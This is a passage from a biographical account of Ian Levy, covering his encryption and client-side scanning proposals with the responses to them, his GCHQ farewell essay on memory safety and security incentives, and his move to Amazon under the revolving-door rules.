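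The signatories also feared abuse, citing an American former police officer who discovered that 104 officers had looked up her driving licence record 425 times. They argued that Britain could not stop other governments from demanding the same function once it existed, and that users who learned of it might stop trusting updates, including those that fix security flaws. Meyer (2019), in *British Spies Tried to End Tech’s Encryption Debate*, pointed out that British law allowed the government to forbid a company from disclosing that it had received such a demand.

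Susan Landau, a professor of cyber security at Tufts University, was more sympathetic to the two men, whom she had met several times. In *Exceptional Access*, Landau (2018) praised the principles as courageous and wanted American law enforcement to adopt them. But she rejected the comparison with crocodile clips, because telephone companies had never promised customers that nobody could listen in, whereas messaging companies had designed their systems to prevent this. She also noted that Britain was worried about Huawei equipment in its networks, and argued that end-to-end encryption was the only protection against interception on untrusted networks.

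That last point is awkward for Levy, because end-to-end encryption guards against an untrustworthy messaging company in the same way that he wanted networks to guard against flawed equipment. Levy and Robinson were right that providers could already add somebody to many chats, so their proposal did not create the weakness. But Signal had already largely fixed it by requiring an existing member's approval, and Green expected others to follow. Investigators who depended on the weakness would have a reason to want a law that stopped companies from fixing it.

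Levy welcomed the letter and said the "hypothetical proposal" had always been a starting point for discussion. In the statement Meyer quoted, he did not answer any of the technical objections. In his interview with Dunn a few months later, Levy repeated that back doors were "monumentally dumb" and said he had wanted a less emotional debate based on evidence. He thought officials should tell people how much a measure would increase the chance of somebody intercepting their messages, and how much it would reduce the chance of somebody blowing them up. The essay gave no figures for either risk. He also asked "privacy from whom", since people knew little about what Facebook did with WhatsApp data. It was a fair question, but a company's use of data doesn't make a hidden listener any safer.

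### The 2022 paper on child safety

Levy and Robinson returned to encryption in July 2022 with a much longer paper, *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*. Companies that can read their users' messages can search them for known images of child abuse, but lose this ability when they adopt end-to-end encryption. Levy and Robinson argued that researchers had concentrated on offenders who swap known images and had missed most of the problem.

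They described seven types of harm. Three involve sharing images: children willingly sending sexual images to each other, people passing on abuse images in disgust or as a joke, and offenders trading them. The others are grooming, one-to-one conversations between offenders, group conversations between offenders, and live abuse that offenders pay to watch and direct. Each calls for a different response. For children who send images willingly, the aim is to educate rather than prosecute them.

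The types also make the statistics easier to interpret. In 2021 the American clearing house for such reports received 29.4 million, many of which seem to have been about people who shared images without sexual interest in children. The UK's National Crime Agency received 102,842 reports and sent out 20,038 for investigation. British police arrested or interviewed more than 6,500 people as a result of industry reports, and the authorities protected more than 8,700 children.

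Levy and Robinson discussed client-side scanning, which checks content on the user's device before it is encrypted. Software reduces each picture to a short code, called a perceptual hash, and compares it with the codes for known abuse images. The code changes little if someone crops or resizes the picture. Apple announced such a system in 2021 but dropped the plan after security researchers and privacy campaigners objected. The paper took up three of the researchers' main criticisms.

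The first objection was that an attacker could make an innocent picture that would trigger the system. Levy and Robinson replied that human moderators check matches before the police see them. This protects people from wrongful investigation, but a moderator may still look at an innocent person's private photograph.

Researchers had also warned that a government could add other material, such as political images, to the list. Levy and Robinson proposed that child protection charities publish a mathematical fingerprint of an agreed list, which would change if anyone altered an entry. Independent auditors would check the contents. The fingerprint would prove that everyone had the same list, but users would still depend on the auditors to know what was in it. They would also depend on future governments to keep the rules unchanged.

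The remaining criticism was that offenders could alter their apps to avoid the check. Levy and Robinson agreed that offenders trading images could do this, but said a child being groomed would have no reason to disable the protection. They suggested that a language model on the child's phone could spot signs of grooming, warn the child and offer to report the conversation. This is the most persuasive part of their case, because the child decides whether anyone else sees the messages. Elsewhere they allowed for automatic reports without the user's approval, which are much harder to reconcile with private messaging.

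Levy and his co-author, Crispin Robinson, wrote that they had found no reason why client-side scanning could not be safe in many situations. They also said that their paper was not government policy, a design, a full security analysis or an attempt to reopen the argument over exceptional access. Those limits matter because researchers objected to scanning largely over how a real system might fail and what a government might later do with it.

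Ross Anderson, a professor of security engineering at Cambridge, published a response that October. He welcomed the paper's wider view of the problem but doubted that the technology could do what governments wanted. He thought the debate should start from the needs of children at risk of violence, who depend on local police, social workers and teachers. He regarded the idea of replacing those people with AI as magical thinking.

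### Why they doubted machine learning

Some commentators had suggested that companies could leave messages encrypted and use machine learning to find offenders from metadata, such as who contacted whom and how often. Levy and Robinson had doubts about this, and tested the idea against a system that Facebook had built to find spammers, scammers, and fake or hijacked accounts. At one setting, 95% of the accounts it flagged were abusive, and it found half of all the abusive accounts. About 5% of Facebook accounts were abusive in this sense, but child abusers are far rarer.

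The table shows why that matters, using an illustrative case in which one account in 10,000 belongs to a child abuser and the system is just as good at telling abusers' accounts from everyone else's.

| Per million accounts | Facebook's abusive accounts | Child abusers (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts the system should find | 50,000 | 100 |
| Accounts it finds | 25,000 | 50 |
| Innocent accounts it flags | about 1,320 | about 1,380 |
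| Share of flagged accounts that are correct | 95% | about 3.5% |

The police would have to investigate almost 28 innocent people for every offender. PhotoDNA, a widely used perceptual hash, wrongly matched about one image in 50 billion in private tests that did not include deliberate attempts to fool it.

Levy and Robinson expected the real results to be worse than Facebook's. A spammer has to contact thousands of people, which leaves a pattern, while a groomer contacts only a few and tries to seem normal to them. Developers would also struggle to find reliable training examples without seeing the messages. The police could hardly ask a judge for a warrant on the grounds that "Our AI says Person X is probably involved in something dodgy".

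This is a strong argument against treating a metadata score as evidence of a crime. It is weaker against milder measures, such as limiting a suspicious new account's ability to contact children, because a mistake there harms an innocent user much less.

### UK policy in 2026

The UK has not settled either dispute. On 16 November 2026 Ofcom announced new rules in *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026), but left out client-side scanning because it has no power over devices. Alexander Martin reported in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (2026) that large platforms will have to look for abuse images only in content that users share publicly. If Parliament approves the rules, they will take effect in February 2027. The Online Safety Act separately lets Ofcom order a company to search private messages with accredited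 software, but Ofcom has not announced that any has been accredited.

Exceptional access is now before the courts. Apple, Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals brought cases against the Home Secretary, and the Investigatory Powers Tribunal issued *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026) on 19 November. The tribunal confirmed that the government had secretly ordered Apple to keep the ability to read data in iCloud, its online storage service, according to Martin's *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (2026). Apple had responded by withdrawing its strongest iCloud encryption from British users. The order concerns stored data rather than a hidden participant in a chat, but ministers refused for almost two years to say whether it existed. The signatories of the 2019 letter had warned about this kind of secrecy, and it is hard to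 reconcile with Levy and Robinson's sixth principle. In the first half of 2027, the tribunal will consider whether the order was lawful.

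## Leaving government and joining Amazon, 2022 to 2026

Levy announced his departure from GCHQ on 27 October 2022 in *So long and thanks for all the bits*, an essay of about 6,000 words on the NCSC's website. The title adapts a line by the comic novelist Douglas Adams. Much of the essay dealt with what Levy thought the security profession was still getting wrong.

### The argument of the farewell essay

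Most of the essay's ten lessons share the idea that security fails when a job falls to people who can't do it, and that everyone then blames them for failing. Levy wanted each job to go to whoever was able to do it. If they had no commercial reason to take it on, he wanted government to pay for it or require it by law.

Capacity Media's *Learn from your mistakes, departing cyber security expert tells industry* reported that Levy used the B-17, an American bomber of the Second World War, as his example. The controls for its flaps and landing gear sat side by side and looked alike. Pilots who meant to retract the flaps after landing sometimes retracted the wheels instead, and the aircraft dropped onto its belly. The air force called this pilot error until a psychologist, Alphonse Chapanis, saw that the cockpit design was at fault. He put a small rubber wheel on one control and a wedge on the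 other so that tired pilots could tell them apart by touch.

Levy thought cyber security still blamed users, as pilots had been blamed, "for not being able to operate a terrible design safely". He had said much the same about passwords for years. In the essay he also objected that the profession expected programmers to write flawless code and criticised companies when a hostile state broke in.

The comparison with the B-17 is limited because nobody was trying to make its pilots pull the wrong lever. Attackers respond to a better design by looking for another way in, so somebody has to keep paying for improvements, which makes it harder to settle who pays than it was for a rubber wheel.

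### Memory-safe processors

Levy's technical example was memory safety. Suppose a program sets aside space for a name of 16 characters and an attacker sends 200. If the program doesn't check the length, the extra characters overwrite whatever is next in memory. If that includes the address of the program's next instruction, the attacker can take control. Researchers described the problem in 1972, but Levy said about 400 memory safety flaws were reported in early 2022 alone.

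C and C++, the languages in which most operating systems are written, leave these checks to the programmer. Telling programmers to be more careful has not worked, because a large product contains millions of lines of code and an attacker needs only one mistake. Levy supported having the processor do the checks instead.

The best-known design is CHERI, from the University of Cambridge and the American research institute SRI International. In an ordinary processor, a pointer, which tells a program where to find something in memory, is just a number. CHERI adds limits to each pointer that set which memory the program may reach through it and what it may do there. The processor checks every use and stops the program when it tries to write the seventeenth character. A hidden marker shows whether anyone has tampered with the pointer. Developers can often adapt old C and C++ code with modest changes,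 but pointers take up twice as much space, and an attacker who can no longer hijack a program may still be able to crash it.

Chip makers and software companies each had little reason to commit to such processors before the other did. The British government therefore put about £70 million into a programme called Digital Security by Design, the sort of intervention Levy had in mind, and in January 2022 the chip designer Arm released Morello, a prototype board using CHERI.

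Progress since then has been slow. Codasip, a smaller chip designer, announced a commercial CHERI design in 2023, and supporters formed an industry alliance the following year. In February 2025, 21 researchers from universities and companies called for memory safety standards, as one of them announced on Light Blue Touchpaper, the blog of Cambridge's security researchers (*Monthly Archives*, 2025). A standard would help with the problem Levy described, because buyers could then write memory safety into their contracts.

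Safer programming languages have produced clearer results. Google reported in 2024 that memory safety flaws had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%, after its engineers switched to languages such as Rust for new code. These languages automatically prevent most of the memory mistakes that programmers kept making, which supports Levy's principle. But their success weakens the case for waiting for new processors, whose main advantage is now protecting the huge amount of old code that nobody will rewrite.

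### Certificates and commercial incentives

Levy was scathing about schemes that certify products as secure. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted him as saying they usually make systems less secure, because owners stop thinking about risk once they have a "certificate of goodness". He named NESAS, a scheme for telecoms equipment run by the mobile industry's trade body, the GSMA, as one of the worst examples. The scheme's findings were 21 letters, one for each category of requirement. A network operator could learn from them whether a product complied, but not what would happen if an attacker got into that product in the operator's own network.

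This appears to conflict with his essay on children's software, in which he had wanted safety standards like those for car seats, but the two positions are compatible if the standard suits the person relying on it. Unlike a parent buying a car seat, a telecoms operator has engineers who can assess the product, and the danger depends heavily on where they install it. Levy's criticism is therefore strongest where a certificate replaces a judgement the buyer could have made.

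He then turned to the companies that make the products. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in December 2020, Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in an update to the company's software, which businesses and government agencies used to manage their networks. Levy took up an argument by the American writer Matt Stoller that the underlying problem was SolarWinds' private equity ownership. Levy wrote that the owners had behaved like people who wanted to make money, and that governments were expecting such companies to manage national security risks "by proxy, often without even telling them".

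Ownership can't be the whole explanation. The same Russian service got into Microsoft's corporate email in late 2023, although Microsoft had far more money to spend on security than SolarWinds. The attackers began by guessing the password of an old test account that lacked multi-factor authentication, so Microsoft had also neglected basic security. Levy's wider point about incentives is therefore stronger than the particular point about private equity.

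His remedy was to stop shouting "DO MORE SECURITY!" at companies. Government would sometimes regulate them instead, as with the telecoms security law of 2021. At other times it would have to pay, especially for what he called "paranoid lunatic national security stuff" that no ordinary customer would buy. Companies may then neglect basic protections in the hope that the taxpayer will fund them. Levy's distinction between ordinary and national security work addresses this in principle, but the two are hard to separate. For example, careful control over software updates protects both SolarWinds' ordinary customers and the US government.

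At an event at RUSI that year, Levy spoke about SS7, the decades-old system that telephone networks use to exchange calls and messages. He said that "the people who understand how it's working are dying because they're old". No operator can replace SS7 alone, because it still has to exchange calls with all the others.

Levy also applied the argument to the country as a whole. China dominated much of the world's electronics manufacturing, and he said that "doing more awesome research" would not be enough to give Britain a lead in the technologies its security depended on. He argued that government would have to help create demand for British products and protect the companies making them from theft and unwelcome takeovers. He suggested building groups of companies that depended on one another, because rivals would find a group harder to copy than a single firm. Ministers had gained new powers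 to block takeovers that January, under the National Security and Investment Act. Creating demand is harder because officials must guess which technologies will succeed, and Levy called this kind of market shaping "uncomfortable".

### Learning from incidents

Levy wanted the profession to study its failures as aviation does, and supported the US Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government set up in 2022 to investigate major incidents and publish what went wrong. The board's most forceful report, in 2024, found that a Chinese break-in at Microsoft had been preventable and that the company's security culture was inadequate. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese attacks on American telecoms companies. Unlike an air accident investigation agency, which has permanent staff and legal powers, the board relied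 on part-time members whom a new administration could remove at once.

The essay ended with Levy's own idea for recording incidents in a computer-readable form. Investigators usually describe an attack in prose, and much of the detail stays confidential to protect the victim. Levy proposed breaking each incident into standard pieces, such as how the attacker got in, which weaknesses they used and which defences failed. Analysts could then search for patterns across many incidents instead of reading reports one at a time. According to Computer Weekly, he thought this would help the NCSC work with its peers while preserving victims' privacy.

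It followed naturally from his demand for evidence, and would have filled a gap in the yearly figures for Active Cyber Defence, which counted attacks but seldom showed what harm they did. However, organisations that report incidents may not be typical of those that suffer them, and an unusual combination of details can identify a victim even without a name.

### Colleagues' tributes

The NCSC held a farewell party at its London headquarters on the Tuesday after the announcement. Ciaran Martin, its former chief executive, returned to give a speech. He had written online that he struggled to think of another civil servant in his 23 years who had done as much good in a specialist field. He also called Levy "an occasional royal pain in the arse", according to The Record. Levy's leaving present was the rotor assembly from a Fialka, a Cold War cipher machine used across the Eastern Bloc.

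When Levy left, Rob Joyce, director of cyber security at the NSA, called him an excellent partner. Richard Benyon, who had served on the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence agencies, praised his ability to explain the subject to a layman. Outside government, Jaya Baloo, security chief at the antivirus company Avast, told The Stack that she had often disagreed with Levy but that he "genuinely listened". Chris Wallis, founder of the security company Intruder, said Levy had supported start-ups and often judged their competitions.

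Steven Murdoch, a professor of security engineering, was more concerned about Levy's successor. He called it ridiculous that the technical lead of such an important organisation earned less than £150,000, when public sector managers could earn more than £250,000. Levy did not publicly give pay as a reason for leaving.

He faced a few months of "enforced gardening leave", when a departing employee is paid but stays away from work. When The Record asked what came next, he answered "a Proper Job", the name of a Cornish beer. He told The Stack that he hadn't quite decided, but Capacity Media understood that he was awaiting approval for a post outside government. He had good reason to be evasive, because government rules tell officials not to accept or announce a job before they have permission.

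### The move to Amazon and the revolving door

Sky News reported on 17 November 2022 that Levy was going to Amazon. Coast FM's *Amazon poaches top National Cyber Security Centre exec Levy* (2022) said the move could revive the controversy about the "revolving door" between government and the private sector. Levy had run his own company before joining GCHQ, according to Alexander Martin in *NCSC's Ian Levy to join Amazon as senior executive*.

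Amazon and its cloud computing arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had won £600 million in UK government contracts since 2017, according to Tech Monitor. In 2021 the Financial Times reported that AWS would also host secret material for GCHQ and the other intelligence agencies. No public source says that Levy had any part in that deal. Liam Maxwell, the government's national technology adviser, had made a similar move before Levy, according to Civil Service World's *National technology advisor Liam Maxwell set to depart government*.

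The *Business appointment rules for Crown servants* (2025) set out the reasons for concern. An official who hopes for a job may favour the company while still in office. After leaving, he may exploit his contacts or his knowledge of future policy, and his new employer may gain an unfair advantage from what he has learned about its competitors. The last risk matters most for someone in Levy's position, because the NCSC examined products from many companies and GCHQ knew of flaws that it had not disclosed to their makers. Former intelligence officers are still bound by the Official Secrets Act, but they also still know which technologies they distrust.

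Sky reported that Levy would work for Amazon itself and not for AWS, which sells cloud services to government. This would reduce the most direct conflict of interest, but the safeguard is limited because Amazon owns AWS and benefits from its contracts.

The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised on jobs taken by former ministers and the most senior officials. It could recommend a waiting period, a ban on lobbying government, or a bar on certain kinds of work, for up to two years after the official's last day of paid service. It could also call a job unsuitable. But for senior officials the Prime Minister made the final decision, and the committee relied mainly on publicity because it had no power to punish anyone who ignored its advice. One source told Sky that Levy would probably have to stay out of UK government contracts for at least 12 months.

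In Maxwell's case, government sources had told PublicTechnology that the rules were legally binding on civil servants. ACOBA's experience suggests that this meant little in practice. In its *21st Report*, the chair, Lord Pickles, wrote, "The system is bust and needs fixing," and asked for sanctions that would include legal action. In the four years to March 2024, the committee dealt with more than 800 applications and recorded 29 breaches, most of which it believed were inadvertent. That is a low rate, but the committee could only investigate breaches that somebody reported. Pickles also defended a "controlled" revolving door, arguing that government needs people with outside experience and that they need to be able to leave.

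A search found no published advice or conditions on Levy. ACOBA did publish advice on others from GCHQ, including Ciaran Martin and Gaven Smith, its former director general for technology. But its remit covered only directors general and above. Departments handled everyone below that rank, and the intelligence agencies had their own version of the rules.

Official documents differ on whether Levy was a director general or a director. In June 2023 the King made him a Companion of the Order of St Michael and St George (CMG), an honour usually given for serving the country's interests abroad. The official notice in the Gazette, *Order of Saint Michael and Saint George* (2023), gives his title as "Director General, Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office", but the government's *The King's Birthday Honours 2023 Overseas and International List* (2023) gives it as "Director" in the same department.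 His application should have gone to ACOBA if he was a director general, but the decision belonged to his own organisation if he was a director. Pickles had complained that the system tolerated risks at director level, where officials make many of the commercial decisions.

The honours lists seem to use the Foreign Office's name for GCHQ staff, so the mention of it does not mean that Levy had moved there. The Foreign Secretary is the minister responsible for GCHQ. The *New Year Honours 2023 Overseas and International List* (2022) also described Gaven Smith as a Foreign Office director general, but ACOBA's *Smith, Gaven* gives his post as director general for technology at GCHQ.

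Any conditions on Levy would have expired by the end of 2025, because he joined Amazon in 2023 and conditions could last no more than two years from his last day of government pay. The committee no longer exists. On 13 October 2025, its work on senior officials passed to the Civil Service Commission and its work on ministers to the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards, according to the government's guide, *Business Appointment Rules*.

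### His work at Amazon

Levy announced the new job himself, according to Capacity Media's *Amazon takes delivery of Ian Levy as distinguished engineer*. The Org, a website that publishes company organisation charts, dates the job to 2023. His title, distinguished engineer, is one of Amazon's highest technical ranks, for people whose influence comes more from expertise than from managing a large staff.

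According to RUSI's biography of him, he works in Amazon Security, where he is responsible for "driving invention of new security capabilities" against changing threats. He also helps "builders", Amazon's word for the people who create its products, make them safer for customers. The role covers builders "across Amazon", which presumably includes AWS. The biography published by Aspen Digital, the technology programme of the Aspen Institute, an American policy organisation, has identical wording, so the two almost certainly share a source. Neither biography names a product or project that he has worked on.

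The job fits the argument of his farewell essay. A company of Amazon's size can change a default setting once and protect customers who would never have changed it themselves, much as the NCSC's automated services protected public bodies. The public record does not show whether Levy has brought about any such change.

He has stayed involved in public policy. RUSI lists him as a distinguished fellow in its cyber and technology group, and he belongs to Aspen's Global Cybersecurity Group. He is a chartered engineer, and holds fellowships from two professional bodies, the Institute of Mathematics and its Applications and the British Computer Society. But he has been much less visible than he was in government, and there is no known talk, paper or public statement by him on AI since 2023.
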